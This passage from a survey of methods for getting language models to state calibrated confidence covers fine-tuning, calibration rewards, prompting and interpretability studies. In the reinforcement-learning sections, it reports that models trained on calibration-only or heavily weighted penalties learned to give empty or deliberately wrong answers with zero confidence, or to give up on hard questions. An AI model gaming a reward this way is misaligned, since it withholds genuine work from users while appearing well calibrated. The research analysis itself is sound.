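Transfer also depended on the training set. When GPT-3 was trained on multiplication and division instead, its squared error on the multi-answer questions was 36.3, barely better than the answer logit's 37.4, and its calibration error was 40.7. Few labels in that training set were above 50%, because GPT-3 did badly on most of the sub-tasks. The fine-tuned model seemed to write only percentages it had seen as labels, so it had few ways to express high confidence.

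### What GPT-3 had learned

A model that transfers even moderately well must have learned something beyond its training examples. Lin and colleagues first investigated what this was using few-shot prompts, which include examples but leave the model's parameters unchanged. For each test question, they drew between 1 and 50 examples at random from the Add-subtract set. Calibration was poor with a few examples, began to improve at 25, and at 50 was close to that of the fine-tuned model, which was trained on more than 2,500.

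Fifty examples can cover only a tiny part of CalibratedMath, so Lin and colleagues doubt that GPT-3 learned new signs of difficulty from them. They suggest that it already had internal features related to correctness and learned from the examples which ones to use. For this experiment, however, they averaged the five most likely confidence tokens, weighted by probability. The result therefore depends partly on token probabilities, which makes it weaker evidence about the confidence GPT-3 would write by itself.

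The fine-tuned model was not simply putting its answer logit into words. If it had been, stated confidence and the answer logit should have succeeded and failed together. But stated confidence did much better on multi-answer questions, and the errors of the two methods were only moderately correlated across the multiplication and division sub-tasks. Copying the answer logit would have improved GPT-3's score on multiplication and division, so GPT-3 also failed to use information it had.

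Another possibility was that GPT-3 relied on surface cues, such as giving low confidence whenever a question contains large numbers. To test this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the same labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multi-answer questions, its squared error was 29.7, against 29.0 for GPT-3's stated confidence in words, a negligible difference. The gap was larger on multiplication and division, at 17.7 against 12.7, but the regression was fitted to addition and subtraction, so it had no data on how hard multiplication is. The test rules out these cues as a full explanation, though GPT-3 may have used subtler ones.

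The most direct evidence comes from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. Lin and colleagues obtained an embedding for each question and answer from a version of GPT-3 tuned to judge similarity of meaning. They trained a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of those numbers to predict whether the answer is right. Its squared error was 14.0 on multiplication and division, better than the regression on surface cues, but 31.2 on multi-answer questions, slightly worse than the regression. The embeddings therefore contained some information about correctness. However, they came from a different version of GPT-3, and the probe's results do not prove that the fine-tuned model used this information. Lin and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

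### Calibration and honesty

Lin and colleagues wanted stated confidence to draw on something internal because training a model to state how sure it is would then be one component of honesty. They define an honest model as one that can put all of its internal representations into words and does not misstate any of them. Such a model could alert people to a mistaken or malign internal state so they could act on it.

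"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" acknowledges that a calibrated model might still be dishonest, because it could imitate a well-calibrated person without having that person's beliefs. The paper considers this unlikely if calibration holds up across diverse questions, and GPT-3's unusual pattern of mistakes does make it hard to explain the results as imitation of people. But a model could also learn to predict its own mistakes as an outside observer would, by noting which types of question it tends to get wrong. Training on labels based on success rates by question type teaches a model to do this. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could learn to state roughly how reliable it was, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-3 was reporting an internal state. Later experiments address that question more directly.

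### Why a proper scoring rule rewards the true probability

Lin and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled than their group labels, but OpenAI's interface made fine-tuning easier. A scoring rule grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is an example. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states $q$, its expected squared error is

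$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model's choice of $q$ affects only $(q-p)^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$.

The absolute error looks like a reasonable penalty but lacks this property. Its expected value is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. At $p = 0.7$, the expected penalty is 0.42 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1, so a model trained on it would learn to be overconfident.

A proper scoring rule is practical because nobody needs to know $p$ to use it. Each answer only needs to be marked right or wrong, so 10 × 10 = 100 counts as right however badly the model does at other multiplications. If the model has any signal that an item is easy, training rewards it for using that signal.

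### ConfTuner

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, built this idea into fine-tuning. They objected that group labels like those of Lin and colleagues assume every question in a group is equally hard. Their method has the model answer a question and then reads the probability it gives to each possible confidence token, from 0 to 100. If $q_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

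$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Suppose the model gives probability 0.7 to "90" and 0.3 to "20". If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.58. If it is right, the loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.20. Training lowers this loss by moving probability towards tokens with smaller errors. Ordinary fine-tuning towards a label of "90" would penalise probability on "89" as much as probability on "20", whereas this loss gives nearby numbers similar penalties.

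The expected loss is a weighted average over the tokens, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the token with the lowest expected loss. By the algebra above, that is the token closest to the true probability. For example, if an answer has a two-thirds chance of being right, all the weight should be on "67".

Li and colleagues trained three open-weight models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They tested the models on HotpotQA and on four datasets not used in training. Without this training, the models' stated confidence was generally much too high.

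| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | Mean ECE, all five datasets | Mean AUROC, all five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

The gains transferred unevenly. Llama's ECE on trivia questions fell from 0.19 to 0.04, while Qwen's ECE on grade-school mathematics stayed at 0.13. Training data mattered here too. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on the mathematics problems instead, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 rather than 0.04.

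Accuracy fell in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, usually by less than three percentage points and at most by about six. But the method needed only 2,000 questions with one answer each and four minutes of training on four graphics processors. SaySelf, an earlier method that estimates its labels by sampling, used 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama to state its confidence in answers written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Llama's stated confidence had a mean ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own, and a slightly higher AUROC (0.63 compared with 0.59). Llama had no access to GPT-4o's internal states. A model can therefore state fairly well-calibrated confidence in an answer by judging it from outside, so good calibration alone is weak evidence that a model is reporting its own internal state.

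### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

Reinforcement learning has a model produce outputs, scores each with a number called a reward, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Because a reward for right answers alone makes models overconfident, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

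$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Unlike the earlier methods, RLCR trains the answers and the confidence together, so a model could learn to answer wrongly on purpose, state zero confidence and be perfectly calibrated. Whether this gets a higher reward than a genuine attempt depends on how much weight calibration has in the reward. The table gives the expected reward for a genuine attempt with a chance $p$ of being right and stated confidence $q = p$. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0 under every rule.

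| Reward | Expected reward for an honest attempt | At $p$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $p$ | 0.30 |
| Brier penalty only | $-p(1-p)$ | −0.21 |
| RLCR | $p^2$ | 0.09 |
| RLCR with the penalty doubled | $2p^2 - p$ | −0.12 |

RLCR always rewards an honest attempt more than a deliberate mistake, and a better answer more than a worse one. Damani and colleagues proved that the same is true for any bounded proper scoring rule if the reward for correctness is large enough. This guarantee can fail for the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit.

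When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested more reward rules on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They used HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked passages needed for the answer. Doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy on the hardest questions to 10%, compared with 21% under the correctness-only reward, and on the easiest from 63% to 53%. The model gave up more often on the questions it was least likely to answer correctly, as the formula predicts. RLCR's own weighting left accuracy almost unchanged. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but did no harm on another, so a developer who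 tests on only one dataset might miss the problem.

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the relevant passages, so that the training data would include questions the model could not reliably answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

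| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, training with the correctness reward made calibration worse. RLCR halved the error there, but the resulting ECE of 0.21 is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers.

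Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from writing out an analysis. When the model trained only for correctness was asked to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without the analysis, using fewer than half as many tokens.

RLCR's advantage was less clear for ranking answers. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer tokens from the model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence. The ECE of these token probabilities was 0.36, because the model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning and then gave the answer tokens probabilities near 1. On the other six datasets, RLCR's stated confidence ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for token probability. After training on mathematics, RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics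 problems, while a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge answers reached 0.78. The judge did worse than RLCR on new subjects, and it requires running a second model.

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment on Qwen3-8B, a newer model that already had extensive further training. ECE was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with the correctness reward, a much smaller improvement than on the older model. AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58 on HotpotQA, but from 0.62 to 0.71 on the other datasets. Accuracy again stayed about the same.

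### Successors in 2026

The smaller gains on newer models may be due to the confidence these models state before this training begins. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. All three nearly always stated one of a few high confidence values, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model moved between a few common values and became better calibrated on average, but its confidence did not become better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

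This happens because reinforcement learning trains a model only on the outputs it produces, so a confidence value it rarely writes has little chance to earn a reward. Wang and colleagues proved that the training signal for each value is proportional to the probability of writing it. If a model writes "30%" once in a thousand answers, training will only slowly make it more common, even where 30% would be right. In 2022, GPT-3 similarly could not express high confidence because its labels contained so few high values.

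Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning that gives the model examples from across the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer's confidence label is the average of its score and the model's success rate on that question. If 30 of the 50 are right, right answers get a label of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, and the average label is still 0.6, the true success rate. In effect, this replaces Lin and colleagues' group with a single question and gives right and wrong answers different labels. The model learns low confidence from its wrong answers, but the training leaves out their reasoning so that the model does not learn to repeat the mistakes. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement-learning methods, starting with CalibSFT improved both calibration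 and discrimination and left accuracy about the same.

*RL-ARC* (2026) trains the model to state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its final answer, and uses both confidence estimates to improve calibration.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward to suit a common use of confidence, in which a system answers when its confidence is high and passes other questions to a person or a stronger model. They measure coverage at 5% risk, which is the largest share of answers a user could accept, taking the most confident first, with no more than 5% of the accepted answers wrong. A model with a low ECE can still do badly on this measure. For example, if it writes "0.9" for most of its answers and 10% of those are wrong, no confidence threshold can select a more accurate subset of them.

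The CARE method pools 384 answers to different questions and sorts them by confidence. For each of several error limits, it finds the confidence threshold that lets a user accept the most answers without exceeding the limit. It then rewards right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and penalizes the reverse. Further rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence values instead of a few round ones.

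Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Qwen2.5-7B with this method and compared it with RLCR on the same model. On mathematics, average coverage at 5% risk rose from 0.8% to 42.4%, and AUROC from 0.68 to 0.84, with accuracy unchanged at 73.1%. After training on HotpotQA, coverage rose from 34.7% to 74.7% on that dataset, but only from 12.3% to 23.6% on unfamiliar ones. The coverage figures are somewhat optimistic because each threshold is chosen using the correct answers to the test questions, whereas a user would have to choose it from earlier data.

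CARE ranked answers better, but RLCR was better calibrated on familiar questions. Even after Rodriguez and Rohrbach rescaled the confidences from both methods, RLCR had the lower ECE on mathematics (0.087 against 0.125) and on HotpotQA (0.019 against 0.080). CARE's gains also varied by model. On Gemma 4 E2B, coverage on mathematics rose from zero to only 0.7% at 5% risk, but from zero to 37.7% at 10% risk. RLCR is therefore the better choice for reading a stated "70%" as a probability on familiar questions, and CARE is better for deciding which answers to check.

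## Asking for confidence in the prompt

Training a model to state its confidence requires access to its parameters. Prompting works on any model, but the result depends heavily on what the prompt asks for.

### Five kinds of prompt

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested four kinds of prompt on chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) tested a fifth, which asks for a full distribution over answers.

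| Prompt | What it asks for | Confidence used |
|---|---|---|
| Answer plus probability | The model's "best guess" and, in the same reply, its chance of being right, from 0 to 1 | The stated number |
| Follow-up question | An answer, then in a second message "the probability that your guess is correct" | The stated number |
| Several guesses | A set number of "best guesses and the probability that each is correct" | The highest number |
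| Verbal phrase | An answer and a phrase from a list, from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance" | A probability assigned to the phrase |
| Full distribution | Every possible answer, with probabilities that sum to 1 | The highest number |

Asking for several guesses draws on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Tian and colleagues converted the phrases to probabilities in two ways, using either a survey of 123 people or the model's own accuracy when it used that phrase on other questions from the same dataset.

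They compared these prompts with sampling agreement, because most of the models did not return token probabilities. The table gives ECE for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in June 2023, on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
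| Answer plus probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Follow-up question | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrase, converted by survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, converted by accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

Four guesses gave much better calibration than one. Asking for the probability in a second message made calibration worse on all three datasets, although the question was nearly the same.

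The advantage of stated confidence over sampling agreement is smaller than it appears in the table. After Tian and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every method, the Brier score on TriviaQA was 0.142 for agreement and 0.144 for four guesses. On SciQ the scores were 0.223 and 0.209, and a wide gap remained only on TruthfulQA (0.345 and 0.284). How well stated confidence performed also depended on the model. For Claude 1 on TriviaQA, agreement did better, with a Brier score of 0.117 compared with 0.160 for a single stated probability.

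In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that agreement among sampled answers is a better guide than stated confidence. Both studies used models that are now obsolete, but the disagreement continues.

A model asked for several guesses can give two rival answers probabilities that add up to 110%. Asking for the full distribution corrects this. For open questions, where the possible answers can't all be listed, Wang, Ma and Liu added a "None of the above" option to take the remaining probability. They tested GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice and open questions.

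| Prompt (GPT-4.1) | ECE, multiple choice | ECE, open | AUROC, multiple choice | AUROC, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plus probability | 0.263 | 0.277 | 0.648 | 0.679 |
| Two guesses | 0.178 | 0.186 | 0.734 | 0.705 |
| Full distribution | 0.136 | 0.100 | 0.760 | 0.718 |

Accuracy barely changed. Part of the gain comes from making the numbers sum to 1. When the researchers dropped that instruction and rescaled the model's numbers themselves, ECE on multiple-choice questions was even lower, at 0.109. On open questions, however, AUROC fell to 0.674, so the model's own allocation helped separate right answers from wrong ones there.

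The method did badly on olympiad mathematics. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, got 73.4% of problems right when it gave one answer with a probability, but 67.0% when it had to give a distribution over possible answers. Its ECE rose from 0.239 to 0.305. Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that a step-by-step derivation leads to a single result, so the model has no plausible alternatives to list. Reinforcement learning with the RLCR reward recovered the lost accuracy.

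### Clustering and digit weighting

Stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers even when the prompt is changed. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B labelled the 872 film-review sentences in the SST-2 test set as positive or negative and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for each. It used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its confidences were exactly 95.

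This is a practical problem for anyone who wants a person to check doubtful answers. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of the labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next threshold set aside 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. A user who needed 98% accuracy therefore had to check another 16% of the labels, because the model's confidences allowed no threshold in between.

A coarser scale did not help. On a scale from 0 to 9, Qwen3-32B used seven values, and most of its confidences were 8 or 9. Reasoning before the answer did not make much difference either. Averaged over four datasets, the five most common values made up 92% of the model's confidences without reasoning and 89% with it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, the figures were 96% and 90%.

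Token probabilities can restore a fine scale. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each position, and the written number discards that information. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace each digit with its expected value:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(x_1 = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(x_2 = d)$$

Here $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ the units digit. Suppose the model's probabilities for the tens digit are 0.8 for 9, 0.15 for 8 and 0.05 for 7, and for the units digit 0.9 for 5 and 0.1 for 0. The tens contribute 87.5 and the units 4.5, so the confidence is 92 rather than 95. Another answer marked "95" might come out at 94 or 88, so the two would no longer tie.

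The formula is approximate because the probabilities for the units digit apply only after the tens digit that the model actually wrote, and the distribution after an 8 could differ from the one after a 9. The error is at most a few points because the tens digit contributes most of the sum. The method also assumes that each digit is a separate token, and a three-digit value such as 100 needs its own rule.

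On SST-2, weighting the digits increased the number of distinct confidence values from 8 to 630. The user who needed 98% accuracy could reach it by setting aside 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. But averaged over the four datasets, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE stayed almost the same (0.235 and 0.234). Digit weighting breaks ties between answers but doesn't correct overconfidence. It also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with many of the closed models that people most often ask for stated confidence.

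Ties can also distort comparisons between methods. One common score averages the accuracy of the remaining answers as a user rejects more and more of them, least confident first. If many answers tie, a researcher has to decide how to draw the curve between thresholds. Agreement among four samples came first of five methods, at 0.808, when the curve was drawn with straight lines. It came last, at 0.683, when the curve was drawn with steps, which count only thresholds a user could choose. Digit weighting scored 0.736 with steps, and the plain stated number scored 0.713. The ranking changed because the curve ends, by convention, at 100% accuracy once every answer has been rejected, so a straight line across a large tied group rises towards 100% even though no threshold could produce that rise.

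### The same answer under different measurements

Choices of this kind can decide whether stated confidence or token confidence looks better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the size of this effect by holding everything else fixed. They gave the answer-plus-probability prompt of Tian and colleagues to five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and whether the answer was correct. Then they fed the same answer back to the model after different texts and measured the length-normalized probability of the answer's tokens each time.

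| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| The original prompt, "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence was the same in both comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.702. It ranked answers better than token confidence read after the bare question, but worse than token confidence read after the original prompt. Token confidence had a higher AUROC after the original prompt than after the bare question in all 20 combinations. In 13 of them, the prompt changed whether stated or token confidence had the higher AUROC, and in 8 the difference between the two was statistically clear with both prompts.

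The average ECE of token confidence hardly changed between the two prompts because large increases in some combinations offset large decreases in others. Token confidence was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. Which prompt gave better calibration therefore depended on how often the model was right. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, but whether it or token confidence had the lower ECE changed with the prompt in 8 combinations.

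Most of the effect came from the instruction to answer briefly. Adding it to the bare question raised token AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, even though the prompt didn't mention confidence. Removing the request for a probability from the full prompt made almost no difference (0.759 and 0.757). This is probably because chat models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability because of its form, even when the model is confident in its content.

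Kim and Kang also varied three other choices:

- **Grading.** Requiring an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting an answer that contains it, moved the ECE gap between stated and token confidence by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 after the original prompt.
- **Combining tokens.** Using only the first token's probability, instead of the length-normalized probability of the whole answer, moved the gap by 0.05 to 0.06.
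- **Estimating calibration error.** Replacing the usual ten bins with other estimators moved it by less than 0.03.

Three contexts and two ways of combining tokens give a researcher six reasonable procedures. In 17 of the 20 combinations, the choice of procedure determined whether stated or token confidence had the higher AUROC.

Published studies differ in whether the prompt asks for confidence. Of the fifteen methods Kim and Kang reviewed from twelve comparisons, nine took the probability-based score from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six from one that did. The two sides of the early conflict also used different prompts, although neither read token probabilities. Tian and colleagues drew ten samples with a prompt that asked only for an answer, while Xiong and colleagues drew five with a prompt that also asked for reasoning and a confidence. Kim and Kang did not test sampling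 agreement, so their experiment can't settle that dispute. It does show that a difference in prompts can reverse such a comparison even when the models' knowledge is the same.

The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, up to 72 billion parameters. It mostly disappeared in multiple-choice questions, where the measure with the highest AUROC never changed. The bare prompt for these questions already asked for a single letter, so the form of the answer was not in doubt. Closed models and answers that follow a chain of thought remain untested.

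Stated confidence also had a weakness, because it depended more on how an answer was spelled than on whether it was right. In a separate test, Kim and Kang wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability. On trivia questions, stated confidence was 0.11 higher for the dataset's main spelling of a correct answer than for the first alternative spelling on its list. Across all four datasets, it was only 0.06 higher for a correct answer than for another model's wrong answer to the same question.

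Kim and Kang recommend that a system that scores its own answers read token probabilities under the prompt that produced them. A threshold or correction fitted under one prompt does not carry over to another. When they moved a fitted correction between contexts, the Brier score worsened in all 20 combinations.

### What "fairly certain" means

Phrases such as "possible" avoid the false precision of "95%", but people disagree about what they mean. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues report in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. A model's phrases could still be useful if it used each one consistently, because a developer could measure how often answers with that phrase are right and show users the number.

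Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured how often seven models were right when they used a given expression of confidence, across seven datasets. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a banana can get a virus, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" 31 times and was right 20 times. That is an accuracy of about 65%, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 47% to 79%.

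They then treated each phrase's measured accuracy as its confidence on new questions. The average ECE was 0.082 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.177 on other datasets, compared with 0.166 for numbers stated by the same models. The same-dataset comparison gives the phrases an advantage, because the researchers had fitted them to marked answers but had not corrected the numbers. Even so, GPT-4o's numbers (0.076) were slightly better calibrated than its phrases on the same dataset (0.086). Tian and colleagues' low ECE for phrases converted by accuracy has the same limitation, because they also fitted and tested each phrase on a single dataset.

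Even the ranking of phrases by accuracy changed between datasets. A phrase that marked more accurate answers than another on legal questions might mark less accurate ones on medical questions. The rank correlation between datasets averaged 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere, and the best model reached only 0.37. The accuracy of answers given with a particular phrase depended largely on how hard the dataset was, and its correlation with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset averaged 0.76. "Fairly certain" is therefore a better guide to how well the model does on that type of question than to whether a particular answer is right.

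Liu and colleagues also object that almost no phrase went with answers that were right less than 10% of the time. This objection is weaker, because three of their datasets had yes-or-no questions. A model that was right only 10% of the time on such questions would do better to give the opposite answer.

Models may seldom express doubt unless the prompt requires a phrase that states their confidence. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

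### Frontier models on hard questions

The most widely reported figures for current models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in dozens of subjects. Models are prompted to give a final answer and a confidence. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the benchmark's leaderboard, reports root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. This gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so the two scores can't be compared directly.

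The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's results as of 1 May 2026. The last column below adds each model's accuracy to its calibration error. This sum is an upper limit on the model's actual average confidence. A model with the same accuracy that stated this confidence for every question would have about the same calibration error.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
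|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

Calibration error is much lower for the stronger models, but the last column shows no such trend. Most of the improvement could come from these models getting more answers right, without stating any lower confidence in their wrong answers.

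By autumn 2026, the leading entry on Scale's board had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39, the error it would have if it stated 94% confidence on every answer. The runner-up had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20, equivalent to stating 67% every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy as the runner-up but an error of 51, so severe overconfidence is not inevitable on hard questions.

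Two features of the benchmark make models look more overconfident than they are. Reviewers considered only questions that several leading models had failed, which selects for questions on which models of that period were confidently wrong. The effect should be weaker for later models, which were not used in the selection. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, in which case a model loses points for justified confidence. According to an earlier version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, a July 2025 investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The benchmark's team partly replicated the finding, and in September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a revised question set that it has been correcting for the past year.

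## What a stated confidence reports

Merdjanovska and colleagues treat stated and token confidence as two measurements of one underlying belief, so they expect the two to agree closely. Other researchers have found only weak agreement. A stated confidence might estimate how likely the answer is to be correct, restate token probabilities, express the model's readiness to stand by its answer, or reflect a manner of speaking learned from training text. The 2022 tests on GPT-3 made it unlikely that the model simply copies the answer logit, but they mostly compared outputs. More recent experiments change a model's internal state and observe the effect on its stated confidence.

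### When and where the confidence forms

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model from 2025, on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, an instruction to pick one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally "Confidence:". A language model processes text from left to right, so its computation at the line break can't depend on the instruction that follows. If the confidence is already present there, the model formed it before the instruction to report it.

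At every token, each of Gemma's 62 layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers altered them in several ways.

| Intervention | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added the average difference between high- and low-confidence cases | Stated confidence rose or fell, with the largest effects at the line break in layers 21–25 and at the final colon in layers 30–35 |
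| Patching | Replaced the answer with an uninformative average, then restored one token's activations | Restoring the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence; restoring the next token recovered none |
| Noising | Replaced one token's activations with an average | Partly disrupted the rating at the line break and at the colon |
| Swapping | Moved the line break's activations from one question to another | Confidence shifted towards that of the question they came from |

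They also blocked some tokens from using information from others. With a short prompt, blocking the colon from using the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from using the line break changed about 21%, so the colon seems to retrieve a confidence that the model formed just after the answer. With the full prompt, blocking the line break from the colon had no effect, so the information can also take another route, probably through the hundred or so tokens of instructions.

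The patching and swapping results also held on mathematics and exam questions, in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and in the reasoning model Magistral Small. Noising the line break made no difference in Magistral, apparently because the reasoning text also carried information about confidence.

### What a 5% share of the variance means

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested whether stated confidence restates token probabilities by comparing it with the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The correlation was 0.23 when Gemma stated its confidence in the same run as the answer, and 0.29 when it rated the answer in a separate run. Log probability explained 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence across questions in the first case and 8.4% in the second. Six summaries of the log probabilities, including the lowest and those of the first and last tokens, together explained 10%. Activations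 at the line break explained a further 38%.

These shares are too low for stated confidence to be a simple restatement of the answer's token probabilities. Noise in the ratings does not explain the low shares, because ratings from the two runs correlated at 0.63, and correcting for that inconsistency would raise the 8.4% only to about 13%.

Average log probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71, so the low share does not show that stated confidence is the better guide. Stated confidence could still be related to the model's uncertainty about the answer despite the low share. It could more closely follow the total probability of an answer's different wordings or the agreement between sampled answers, neither of which the researchers measured.

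The extra 38% comes from a linear probe trained to predict the stated confidence itself, so it shows only that the line break holds information about the coming rating. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues interpret this information as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but it could also reflect a habit of sounding sure about certain topics.

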